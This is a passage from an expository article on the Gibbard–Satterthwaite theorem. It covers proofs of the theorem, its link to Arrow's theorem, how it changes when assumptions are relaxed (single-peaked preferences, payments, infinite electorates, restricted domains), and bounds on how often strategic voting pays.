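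If the joint voter is the dictator, holding everyone else's ballots fixed leaves Ann and Ben with a two-voter rule, which is strategy-proof. As Demuynck shows, this rule is also unanimous, because if Ann and Ben both ranked a first but something else won, Ben could get a by copying Ann's entire ballot. By the two-voter result, either Ann or Ben is the dictator as long as the others' ballots stay fixed.

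We still have to show that the other voters' ballots cannot affect which of the two decides. Suppose Ann decides when the others submit one set of ballots and Ben decides when they submit another. If we change the first set into the second one ballot at a time, we reach a voter, say Cat, whose change makes Ben decide instead of Ann. Pick alternatives a and b that Cat's original ballot ranks in that order, and let Ann rank b first and Ben rank a first. If Cat's original ballot is honest, submitting it lets Ann decide, and b wins. If she submits the other ballot, Ben decides and a wins, so she gains by lying. The same person must therefore decide whatever the others report.

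The theorem is trivial for one voter, but the induction has to start with two. Merging the only two voters would leave a joint voter who always gets his or her way, but this does not show who prevails when the two disagree. The menu argument establishes that.

### From a pivotal voter to a dictator

Another family of proofs identifies the dictator from among the voters who can change the outcome at some profile. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, gives a simple reason for this approach. He shows that a unanimous, strategy-proof rule depends only on the voters' first choices. Suppose x wins at some profile where x is not Ann's favourite, but Ann could make y win by changing her report. Consider a ranking with the same favourite that places y above x. Because only first choices matter, x also wins when Ann reports this ranking. If it were her true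 ranking, she would gain by misreporting to make y win, which contradicts strategy-proofness. So under such a rule, any voter who can change the outcome is already getting their favourite.

*Strategy-proofness and pivotal voters* (Barberà, 1983) proves the theorem directly, using pivotal voters. *Social aggregators* (Eliaz, 2004) traces the later versions to John Geanakoplos, who simplified the proof of Arrow's theorem by starting with identical rankings and changing them step by step. *The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Benoît, 2000) adapts this procedure to voting rules, and *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) uses one sequence of steps to prove both theorems. The proof below follows Reny's sequence.

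The proof relies on a property called monotonicity. Suppose x wins, and the voters then change their rankings so that every alternative a voter placed below x stays below x. A monotonic rule still selects x. For example, if a wins when Ann reports bac, it must also win when she reports abc, because c is still below a.

Every strategy-proof rule is monotonic, meaning that if x wins, it still wins after voters change their rankings without moving any alternative from below x to above it. Suppose the voters make such changes one at a time, and the winner switches from x to y when Ann changes her ranking. Her old ranking must place x above y, or she would have gained by reporting the new one. Her new ranking must then also place x above y. If the new ranking were her true one, she would gain by reporting the old one and getting x. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so x must keep winning.

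Under a monotonic rule, if a voter raises b and leaves the other alternatives in the same order, either the winner stays the same or b wins. Suppose some other alternative y wins after the change. Lowering b again moves nothing above y, so y still wins and must have been the original winner. If the rule is also unanimous, b cannot win when everyone prefers c to b, which Demuynck also proves. If b did win, everyone could move c to the top without moving anything new above b. By monotonicity, b would still win, but unanimity requires c to win.

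Now suppose there are three alternatives and every voter reports acb. By unanimity, a wins. One after another, the voters raise b, each changing her ranking first to abc and then to bac. By the end, everyone ranks b first, so b wins. Since raising b either leaves the winner unchanged or makes b win, there is a first voter, Kim, whose move makes b win. The winner changes when she moves b above a, because a must keep winning as long as it stays at the top of her ranking. The table starts just before that move, when the "earlier voters" already report bac and the "later voters" still report acb.

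| Profile | Earlier voters | Kim | Later voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bac | abc | acb | a |
| 2 | bac | bac | acb | b |
| 3 | bca | bac | cab | b |
| 4 | bca | abc | cab | a |
| 5 | cba | acb | cab | a |
| 6 | cba | acb | cba | a |

Profiles 1 and 2 show Kim's decisive move. In profile 3, the other voters move a below c. Nobody moves anything above b, so b still wins.

In profile 4, Kim moves *a* back above *b*. This change can only leave *b* as the winner or make *a* the winner. If *b* still won, it would also win in profile 1, because each voter ranks the same alternatives below *b* in both profiles. But *a* wins in profile 1, so *a* also wins in profile 4.

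In profile 5, Kim and the earlier voters have moved b below c. Each voter still places the same alternatives below a, so a wins. In profile 6, the later voters raise b above a. This change can only keep a as the winner or make b win, and b can't win because everyone prefers c to b. So a wins again, although everyone except Kim ranks it last.

Dictatorship now follows quickly. Kim can secure a at any profile by ranking it first. When she does, no alternative has moved above a since profile 6, either in her ranking or in the others' rankings, where a was already last, so a wins by monotonicity. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves more generally that if a group gets its shared favourite at one profile where everyone else ranks it last, the group can secure any alternative at every profile by agreeing to rank it first.

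The same argument works for any alternative, so each one has a voter who can secure it. That voter must always be Kim, because if Lee could secure b, then both a and b would have to win when Kim put a first and Lee put b first. Kim is therefore the dictator. If there are more than three alternatives, the same proof works with c in the table standing for c followed by all the others in a fixed order.

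Kim's influence in profile 1 is not unusual by itself. Alice, Bob and Carol were all pivotal at one profile of the Borda count, and none of them was a dictator. Influence at one profile implies power at every profile only if the rule is strategy-proof, as we can see by trying the same steps with a manipulable rule.

Ann, Ben and Cat decide by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically, and raise b in that order. After Ann's move, a still wins by two votes to one. After Ben's, b wins, so Ben takes Kim's place in the table. Plurality produces the listed winners in the first four profiles. In profile 4, Ann reports bca, Ben abc and Cat cab, so each alternative gets one vote and a wins the tie. In profile 5, Ann has moved c to the top, so c wins with two votes. The proof fails here because Ann can gain by lying. If her true ranking is bca, voting honestly elects a, her last choice, while voting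 for c elects c, her second choice. To remove this incentive without changing the winner in profile 4, the rule would have to select a in profile 5 even though two of the three voters put c first.

Apart from the derivation of monotonicity, this proof uses only monotonicity and unanimity. It therefore also proves Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite's 1977 theorem that every monotonic, unanimous rule with at least three alternatives and an unrestricted domain has a dictator. On an unrestricted domain, a monotonic rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose Ann prefers y to x and could change the winner from x to y by lying. If she ranked y first and x second, monotonicity would require both to win, x because it won under her honest report and y because it won under her lie.

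Baryshnikov and Root prove the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem with topology, the study of properties that shapes keep under continuous deformation. They construct one space from the profiles and another from the alternatives, so that a rule corresponds to a continuous map between them. If the rule is monotonic and unanimous, that map can depend on only one voter.

### The link with Arrow's theorem

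Arrow's theorem imposes two conditions on procedures that produce a collective ranking. If everyone prefers x to y, the ranking must place x above y. Its order of x and y must also depend only on how each voter orders those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With at least three alternatives and an unrestricted domain, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

Gibbard's original proof turned a strategy-proof rule into a procedure for combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking. To compare x and y, he moved both to the top of every voter's ranking, kept each voter's order between them, and arranged all the other alternatives in one fixed order. One of the two must then win, because every voter prefers both to any other alternative. The collective ranking places the winner above the loser.

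Independence holds because these adjusted ballots contain no other information about the voters. If everyone prefers x to y, then x is at the top of every adjusted ballot and wins, which satisfies the other condition. The comparisons also have to be free of cycles. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Move all three to the top of every ranking, keeping each voter's order among them. One of them wins, say x. If everyone then moves y down among the rest, nothing rises above x, so x must still win by monotonicity. But then x beats z, which contradicts the assumption that z beats x. The same reasoning works if y or z wins.

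By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking has a dictator, say Dora. Suppose the rule selected w although she preferred x. If every voter moved w and x to the top without changing their relative order, w would still win by monotonicity, so the collective ranking would place w above x. This is impossible, because Dora prefers x and dictates the ranking. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) carries out a similar derivation in a form that a computer can check, and discusses gaps in published proofs.

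Arrow's dictator determines the social ranking of every pair of alternatives, even the bottom two, while a dictator over outcomes determines only which alternative wins.

The difference matters for a committee that places Dora's favourite applicant first and orders the rest by a Borda count of all the members' ballots. Dora decides who gets the post, but the committee can still rank z above y when she prefers y to z, so she is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the procedure violates independence. Suppose Dora reports xyz and the other members' ballots put z above y in the collective ranking. If Dora instead reports yzx, y rises to first place, although nobody has changed their order of y and z.

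Eliaz derives both theorems from a single condition called preference reversal. If a is collectively above b at one profile and b is collectively above a at another, at least one voter must have switched from preferring a to preferring b. When a rule selects only a winner, the winner counts as above every other alternative. Eliaz proves that when there are at least three alternatives, any efficient procedure that satisfies this condition must have a dictator, whether it selects a winner or produces a collective ranking. Monotonicity implies the condition for voting rules, while independence and efficiency together imply it for collective rankings. *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation* (Barberà 2003) also derives both results from one general theorem, by a different route.

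### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish how many profitable lies a manipulable rule allows. Suppose Dora and Ben choose among three alternatives, and the rule selects Dora's favourite at 35 of the 36 profiles. At the remaining profile, Dora reports abc and Ben reports bca, and b wins instead of a.

This rule has no dictator, so the theorem implies that someone can gain by lying. At the exceptional profile, Dora can get a by reporting acb. When Dora reports abc and Ben's own ranking is bac or cba, Ben can get b instead of a by reporting bca. Only these three of the 360 possible misreports benefit the voter who makes them, but they make the rule manipulable in the same formal sense as the Borda count. Estimating how often voters can exploit more familiar rules requires assumptions about how their preferences vary.

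The theorem also does not show how much a voter can gain by misreporting preferences. Rankings record that a voter prefers b to a, but not by how much, so a successful manipulation may bring a large benefit or hardly any. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" purely as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, so the word does not imply bad faith. The term would include a voter who abandons a hopeless favourite for an acceptable second choice.

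Whether people actually lie depends on what they know and how they behave, neither of which the theorem covers. Vlek quotes a remark that the ignorance and stupidity that can keep people from manipulating are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

A rule is not necessarily good just because few misreports benefit the voter who makes them. In the example with Dora and Ben, fewer than one in a hundred misreports do, compared with about three in a hundred under plurality with three voters and three alternatives. But the proportion is this low because the rule gives Dora her favourite at almost every profile.

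## Which assumptions the theorem needs

The proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assume that at least three outcomes are possible, that there are finitely many voters, each of whom may rank the outcomes in any order, and that the rule selects one winner without using money or chance. Dropping some of these assumptions allows strategy-proof rules without a dictator. Theorists have weakened others considerably and found that every strategy-proof rule still has a dictator.

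### Two possible outcomes

When a rule has only two possible outcomes, the only lie that can make a difference is to support the outcome you like less, and under majority voting this never helps. In *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, Mossel and Rácz (2011) list every strategy-proof rule for strict rankings. The list consists of dictatorships, constant rules, and rules with exactly two possible outcomes, a and b, under which a voter who moves a above b never changes the winner from a to b.

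Many familiar procedures belong to this class. Companies weight votes by shareholding, and some parliaments need a two-thirds majority to amend a constitution. These rules have no dictator unless one voter has enough weight to outvote everyone else.

A referendum or a jury's verdict has only two possible outcomes if the options were fixed in advance, but not if the voters themselves narrowed the field. Suppose a committee votes between a and b, and then between the winner and c. Ann ranks the options abc, Ben ranks them bca and Cat ranks them cab. If everyone votes honestly, a beats b and then loses to c, Ann's last choice. If Ann votes for b in the first round, b wins that round and then beats c. Each round has two possible outcomes, but the whole procedure has three, so the theorem applies.

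### Alternatives on a line

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat must decide how much to spend on a library, from 0 to 10 million. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite amount, the peak, and prefers whichever of any two amounts on the same side of the peak is closer to it. Ann's peak is 2, Ben's is 5 and Cat's is 9. The median rule selects the middle peak, 5.

| Voter | Peak | Other voters' peaks | Menu | Best item on the menu |
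|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 and 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 and 9 | 2 to 9 | 5 |
| Cat | 9 | 2 and 5 | 2 to 5 | 5 |

Ann can raise the outcome above 5 by reporting a peak above 5, but she cannot lower it. Cat can lower it but not raise it. Ben already gets his favourite outcome. The same reasoning works for any three peaks, so the median rule is strategy-proof. It is also anonymous.

Taking the average would not be strategy-proof. Honest reports would produce about 5.3, but Cat could raise this to about 5.7 by reporting 10. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule uncompromising if a voter whose peak lies on one side of the outcome cannot change the outcome by reporting a different peak on that side. They show that every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on the line is uncompromising, and that an uncompromising rule whose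 outcome varies smoothly with the voters' peaks, as an average does, must be constant or dictatorial.

The theorem does not apply to the median rule because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings. Of the six ways to rank the amounts 2, 5 and 9, they exclude the two that put 5 last. The proof that Kim is a dictator used all six rankings.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules are possible when voters report only their peaks. An anonymous rule for n voters is strategy-proof if and only if there are n + 1 fixed points, q₁ to qₙ₊₁, such that the outcome is always

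median(p₁, …, pₙ, q₁, …, qₙ₊₁),

where p₁ to pₙ are the reported peaks. Theorists call the fixed points phantom voters, because they enter the calculation like ballots that never change. With three real voters there are four phantoms, and the outcome is the fourth of seven numbers.

| Phantoms | All seven numbers in order | Outcome | Description of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 5, 9, 10, 10 | 5 | The ordinary median |
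| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 9, 10 | 2 | The lowest peak |
| 0, 3, 4, 10 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4 | A median drawn towards 3 and 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 9 | 4 | A constant rule |

The constant rule can be inefficient, since it selects 4 even if everyone wants 9. If the rule must also be efficient, n − 1 phantoms are enough, as Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. The outcome then lies between the lowest and highest peaks. A designer can still favour low or high spending by choosing where to put the phantoms.

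Without anonymity the family is larger. Moulin's general formula assigns a fixed point a_S to every set S of voters, which makes eight points for three voters. A larger set never has a higher point than a smaller set inside it. For each set, take the highest number among its fixed point and its members' peaks, and then select the lowest of these results:

outcome = min over all S of max(a_S, the peaks of the voters in S).

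Dictatorship is one member of this family. If a_S is 0 for every set that includes Dora and 10 for every other set, the formula always yields Dora's peak. Other members give her only limited power. In an example adapted from Barberà, Dora and Ben are the only voters, and the outcome is Dora's peak if it lies between 3 and 6. If her peak is above 6, the outcome is the median of 6 and the two voters' peaks, so it exceeds 6 only if Ben's peak does too.

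We can also describe these rules through winning coalitions. The outcome is the first point, moving up from 0, at which the voters whose peaks have been reached form a winning coalition. For the ordinary median with three voters, any two voters form a winning coalition. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description with the one that uses phantoms.

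Moulin assumed that a rule uses only the voters' peaks. Weymark shows that a strategy-proof rule on this domain uses only the peaks exactly when its range has no gaps. If the council can spend only 2 or 9, for instance, we can't tell from Ben's peak of 5 which of the two amounts he prefers.

Single-peakedness is plausible for many decisions about quantities, and sometimes for candidates who differ mainly in how far left or right they stand. It can fail even for a budget. Suppose Ann would most like to spend 2 on the library, but would rather spend 9 on an excellent one than 5 on a mediocre one. If she honestly reports 2, the median is 5, her last choice of the three. She does better by reporting 9, which makes the median 9. Ben and Cat still have no reason to lie, because their best reports don't depend on whether Ann's preferences are single-peaked.

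### Charging for influence

Money allows a group to choose among three or more alternatives without a dictator, even if the participants may value the alternatives in any way. The standard model assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that a person's utility is the value they place on the chosen alternative minus what they pay. Suppose Dora, Ben and Ann value three alternatives as follows.

| | a | b | c |
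|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 7 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism selects the alternative with the highest total value, here b, and charges each participant for the loss they impose on the others. Without Ben, alternative a would win and be worth 12 to Dora and Ann. Since b is worth only 8 to them, Ben pays the difference of 4.

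Ben can in effect have option a for nothing, b for 4 or c for 8, and these prices depend only on what Dora and Ann report. After paying, he would gain 0 from a and 1 from b, and lose 5 from c. If he reports honestly, he gets b, the best of the three for him. By the same calculation, Dora pays 2 and Ann pays nothing, and neither can gain by lying.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, apart from weights and constants, there is essentially no other way to do this. As Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) recount in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, if there are at least three alternatives and people's values can be any real numbers, every strategy-proof rule that can select each alternative maximises a weighted sum:

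w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + c(x).

Here vᵢ(x) is the value of alternative x to person i, wᵢ is a nonnegative weight, and c(x) is a fixed bonus or penalty for x. At least one weight must be positive. In the example, all the weights were 1 and the constants c(x) were 0. If Dora's weight were 3, a would win by 32 to 29. If only Dora's weight were positive, the rule would be a dictatorship, although she might have to pay a fixed price for some alternatives because of the constants.

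Dictatorship is therefore an extreme case of a large family of rules. Roberts's theorem, however, depends on people's values being unlimited. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) presents a rule for two people whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Suitable payments make honesty optimal under this rule, but the rule does not maximise any weighted sum of the required form.

Payments make sense when participants can judge what an outcome is worth to them in money and can afford to pay that amount. Firms deciding on a shared facility may meet both conditions, but public elections cannot charge voters according to how their votes change the result.

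### Infinitely many voters

Suppose infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, must choose from a finite list of alternatives. We can define a strategy-proof rule by choosing which coalitions are decisive, meaning that they get their way whenever their members agree. The whole electorate is decisive, and a decisive coalition remains decisive if it gains members. The voters common to any two decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition. If the electorate splits into two camps, exactly one of them is decisive. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with these properties an ultrafilter.

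If we group the voters by their favourite alternative, exactly one group is decisive, and its favourite wins. With a finite electorate, we could keep splitting a decisive coalition in two and keeping the decisive part until only one voter remained, who would be a dictator. With an infinite electorate, the splitting may never end, and some ultrafilters contain no finite coalition. Under a rule based on one of these ultrafilters, a single voter who moves between groups never changes which group is decisive. No single voter can affect the outcome, so nobody can gain by lying, but the outcome still depends on the votes as a whole.

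Peter Fishburn discovered that Arrow's theorem similarly fails for infinite electorates. As *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann then showed that the decisive coalitions under Arrow's conditions form an ultrafilter. A procedure is dictatorial exactly when its ultrafilter consists of all the coalitions that include one particular voter.

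Critics object that such a rule has an "invisible dictator". If we sort the voters into a million groups by the last six digits of their numbers, exactly one group is decisive, meaning that it prevails even if all the others oppose it. Sorting them into a billion groups by the last nine digits again leaves exactly one decisive group, which lies inside the first. The decisive groups would narrow in the same way if there were a dictator, but under this rule no voter belongs to every decisive coalition. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) studies these invisible dictators as ideal points that mathematicians add to the ordinary numbers.

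Nobody could use such a rule in practice either. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* shows that Fishburn's result is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has an ultrafilter of this kind. Proving that claim requires some form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without providing a way to construct them. Real electorates are finite, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to them whatever their size.

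### Continuous preferences and several issues

People choosing a site on a map will probably regard two neighbouring sites as almost equally good. Preferences of this kind are called continuous. Barberà and Peleg proved that a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible outcomes must have a dictator even if voters can hold only continuous preferences.

Their earlier proof used a voter who ranks z first and x second. On a map, no distant site x can come second to z, because the sites right next to z are nearly as good as z. Barberà and Peleg instead use a voter whose utility has two peaks, a high one at z and a lower one at x. If z and the sites around it are not on the menu, the voter's best option is x, and the argument continues as before. Continuity alone allows the second peak, unlike single-peaked preferences on a line.

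The median rule extends to several issues if voters' preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. Border and Jordan show that a unanimous, strategy-proof rule must then decide each issue separately, using one of the rules for a line. For example, a council could take the median vote on library spending and the median vote on road spending.

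Even a slight connection between the issues causes trouble. Suppose Ann would like to spend 5 on the library and 5 on roads, while Ben wants 8 and 0, and Cat wants 8 and 10. The medians are 8 and 5. If d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which library and road spending exceed Ann's ideal, suppose her loss is

d₁² + d₂² + 0.2d₁d₂.

The last term means that when the library gets more than she wanted, she would like to spend a little less on roads. An honest report gives her a loss of 9. If she reports 4.7 for roads, the outcome is 8 for the library and 4.7 for roads, and her loss falls to 8.91.

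Border and Jordan prove that if voters' losses may include even small terms of this kind, every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. In 1991 Lin Zhou extended the result to any convex set of alternatives, such as all the ways of dividing a fixed budget among several public goods. A strategy-proof rule on such a set must have a dictator if its possible outcomes vary in at least two dimensions. Separability is hard to defend for budgets, because money spent on one item is usually unavailable for another.

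Limits on what is feasible can have the same effect. Suppose there is money for exactly one of three projects, and Ann, Ben and Cat each want a different one. If they vote on each project separately by majority, every project loses by two votes to one and none is funded. If one supporter is enough, all three win. Barberà describes a theorem he proved with Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme: strategy-proof rules in such settings still decide issue by issue, but the separate results must always be feasible together. When voters may choose only one item from a list, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case.

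### How few rankings are enough

A dictator can be unavoidable even when voters have far fewer rankings to choose from than the theorem allows. Theorists call a domain, meaning a set of allowed rankings, dictatorial if every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on it has a dictator. In 2003 Navin Aswal, Shurojit Chatterji and Arunava Sen identified a large class of such domains. They built on the observation that the standard argument concerns only the top two places in a ranking.

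"Dictatorial Domains" calls two alternatives x and y connected if the domain contains a ranking with x first and y second, and another with y first and x second. A domain is linked if the alternatives can be put in a sequence where the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two earlier ones. Every linked domain is dictatorial. Linking m alternatives takes 2m − 3 connections, each requiring two rankings, so 4m − 6 rankings can be enough. For ten alternatives, that is 34 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

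The theorem can therefore still apply when nobody would ever hold most of the possible rankings. The preferences of a committee comparing ten job applicants who differ in experience, skill and temperament could easily meet this condition. Single-peaked preferences do not meet it, because only neighbours on the line are connected.

Whether a domain is dictatorial depends less on how many rankings it contains than on how those rankings are related. If four alternatives are arranged in a circle, and each voter starts with a favourite and ranks the rest by going round in either direction, there are eight possible rankings. There are also eight single-peaked rankings of four points on a line. The median rule is strategy-proof on the line without being dictatorial, but the circular domain is dictatorial, as Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026) note in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*. They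 add that nobody has yet found a condition that identifies all the dictatorial domains.

Another restriction excludes every profile in which all voters prefer one alternative to another. The usual proofs rely on such profiles, as in the last step of the proof about Kim, where everyone preferred c to b. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, point out that such agreement may be unlikely in a large society with few alternatives. A committee might also have already removed every alternative that all its members rank below the same other alternative. Campbell and Kelly prove that even without these profiles, a strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial if there are at least three voters and at least three possible outcomes.

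The result fails trivially with only two voters. If they disagree about every pair of alternatives, their rankings are exact opposites. If either voter alone changed their report, the two would agree about some pair, so no misreport is allowed and every rule is strategy-proof.

Allowing more profiles can also remove the need for a dictator. Suppose there are three alternatives, x, y and z, and an odd number of voters, and we add the profiles at which everyone ranks z first. The rule selects z at those profiles and otherwise takes a majority vote between x and y. If x wins, at least one voter prefers x to z, so another voter who wants z cannot get it by changing only their own ballot. Campbell and Kelly use this example to show that a large set of profiles does not by itself guarantee dictatorship.

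### Weaker standards of honesty

We could limit the lies that a rule must discourage instead of limiting what people may prefer. People may be unable to report a ranking very different from their true one, because an elaborate lie is hard to work out or because an institution would notice it. A rule is locally strategy-proof if nobody can gain by swapping two adjacent alternatives in their true ranking.

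The theorem fails on the circular domain if strategy-proofness is weakened to rule out only lies that swap two adjacent alternatives. No two of the domain's eight rankings differ by such a swap, so even an anonymous plurality vote meets the weaker condition. The weakening makes no difference on the unrestricted domain. Gabriel Carroll and Shin Sato showed that on many important domains, including this one, a rule that discourages every such swap also discourages every larger lie.

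Panda and colleagues show that a domain must have two properties if it is still to force a dictator under the weaker standard. First, a series of single swaps must lead from any ranking to any other without leaving the domain. Second, from any starting ranking, at least two different alternatives must be able to replace the favourite in a single swap, possibly after other swaps that leave the favourite in place. The unrestricted domain has both properties. When a, b and c are points on a line, the second property fails, because a voter whose favourite is a can only have the ranking abc, and only b can replace a at the top.

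These two properties are enough to force a dictator if local strategy-proofness and unanimity together make the outcome depend only on each voter's favourite. Panda and colleagues do not know whether this always holds, but they prove that any domain with both properties is dictatorial under ordinary strategy-proofness.

Another approach accounts for voters' limited knowledge, since a voter in a large election can only guess what the others will report. Suppose each voter believes the others' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. We might then require only that voters maximise their expected utility by reporting their ranking honestly, whatever that distribution is.

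This barely helps, because Andrew McLennan proved that an anonymous, efficient rule meets the weaker requirement only if it is a random dictatorship, which draws a voter by lot and selects that voter's favourite. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) replaces efficiency with a much weaker condition. For each alternative x, x must win with probability at least 1 − ε in at least one profile where everyone ranks it first. With at least three alternatives, the rule's probabilities must still match those of a random dictatorship to within an amount proportional to ε. An anonymous deterministic rule therefore cannot meet the requirement if ε is small.

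### Payments when money matters unevenly

Roberts's theorem assumes that a pound is always worth the same to the person paying it. Ma and colleagues list reasons to doubt this, including limited budgets, lack of ready cash and aversion to risk. They show that non-dictatorial rules are still possible under some departures from the assumption, but only within strict limits.

The key question is whether a person's preferences are parallel. Suppose Ben would pay 4 more for a than for b when b is free. If his preferences are parallel, he would pay exactly 4 more for a at any price he would be willing to pay for b, such as 100. If paying 100 for b would leave him so short of money that he would add only 2 to get a instead, his preferences are not parallel.

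Ma and colleagues consider deterministic mechanisms that can select every alternative, never pay the participants, and never leave an honest participant worse off than getting their least favourite alternative for free. If everyone's preferences are parallel, weighted versions of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism meet these conditions and are strategy-proof. But if there are at least three alternatives, and people may have any quasi-linear preferences or one additional kind that is not parallel, the only strategy-proof mechanisms that meet the conditions are fixed-price dictatorships. In these, one person chooses from a list of alternatives with fixed prices.

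With a slightly richer set of preferences, the result holds even if the mechanism can pay people or leave them worse off. For example, it holds if each person's utility from each alternative falls with payment at one of two possible constant rates. So payments avoid dictatorship only if the organiser can safely assume a lot about how people value money.

### Rules that select several winners

A voting rule could also leave ties unresolved and return a set of winners. Voters must then compare sets. An optimist, for example, judges a set by its best member, while a pessimist judges it by its worst.

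John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a version of the theorem for this case. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, each of which wins alone at some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can gain by lying, some voter's favourite must always be among the winners. Such a voter is a weak dictator, who can get an alternative into the winning set but cannot keep others out.

If the rule is anonymous, every voter must be a weak dictator. One such rule selects every alternative that at least one voter ranks first. An optimist gains nothing by lying because the optimist's favourite is already in the set. A pessimist gains nothing either, because the worst member of the set is either the pessimist's own favourite or another voter's, which the pessimist cannot remove by lying. With many voters, however, this rule may exclude almost no alternatives. A group that needs a single winner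 must still choose from the set, and if it uses a fixed, non-random rule to do so, the original theorem applies to the whole procedure.

### How often lying pays

A rule would be almost as good as a strategy-proof one if a voter could gain by lying at only one profile in a trillion. But in the earlier plurality example, with three voters and three alternatives, someone can gain by lying at 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six.

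A general result has to exclude rules that are almost dictatorial, such as the one that gave Dora her favourite at 35 of 36 profiles. Researchers therefore measure a rule's distance from strategy-proofness as the smallest share of its outcomes, ε, that would have to change to make it strategy-proof. They also assume an impartial culture, in which each voter's ranking is independent of the others and all rankings are equally likely.

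In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011), Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues calculated the chance that a voter gains by submitting a random ranking at a random profile. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel counted the profiles at which some voter can gain when there are four or more alternatives. Their result applies only to neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. Mossel and Rácz then removed that condition. In the table, n is the number of voters, k is the number of alternatives, and C and C′ are positive constants.

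| Source | Alternatives | Neutral rules only? | What the bound applies to | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | No | Chance of a successful random lie, added up over all voters | Cε⁶ |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Yes | The same | C′ε² |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Yes | Share of profiles at which someone can gain | ε² / (10⁴n³k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | No | The same | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) |

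The definition of ε varies slightly between papers. Friedgut and colleagues measure the distance from dictatorships and from rules with at most two possible outcomes, and Isaksson and colleagues measure it from rules that depend on one voter. Mossel and Rácz measure it from the exact set of strategy-proof rules.

These authors call the share of manipulable profiles non-negligible in the technical sense that it falls no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of voters and alternatives, rather than exponentially. With 100 voters and four alternatives, the bound for neutral rules is below one in 10²⁸, even if we set ε to 1. The bound for all rules is about one in 10²⁷³. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to improve them. The true share for a familiar rule can be much larger, as the small plurality example shows.

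Some decline is unavoidable as the number of voters, n, grows. Under plurality, one voter can change the result only if the leading candidates are tied or nearly tied. Friedgut and colleagues note that any given voter can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences at a share of profiles at most proportional to 1/√n. Multiplying the number of voters by 100 reduces this limit to a tenth of its value.

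Many common rules break ties anonymously and so cannot be fully neutral. Suppose two voters disagree about a and b, and an anonymous rule selects a. If they exchange ballots, anonymity requires a to win again. But exchanging the ballots has the same effect here as exchanging the names of the alternatives, so neutrality requires b to win. Neutrality also fails when an election lists someone who cannot win, such as the dead man Mossel and Rácz mention, who received 828 votes in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate.

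In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested using rules under which a profitable lie may exist but is very hard for a computer to find. Such hardness results concern the worst case. Isaksson and colleagues show that for a neutral rule far from dictatorship, randomly choosing a profile and a voter, then shuffling four neighbouring alternatives in that voter's ranking, produces a profitable lie with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴). A computer that keeps trying random lies will therefore find some that work. But Friedgut and colleagues caution that only a small minority of voters might have these opportunities.

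The impartial culture is the least realistic assumption in this work. Real voters share information, interests and party loyalties, so their rankings are neither independent nor equally likely. But no result of this kind could hold for every distribution of preferences, because under any rule a society might have only profiles in which no voter gains by misreporting.

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, avoid this assumption by measuring how powerful a lie can be instead of how often one works. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot are needed to guarantee that voter a result at least as good as the best lie would. In the Borda example, where Alice made b win by lying, one extra copy of her honest ballot would have left b and c tied at eight points, and two would have made b win outright with ten.

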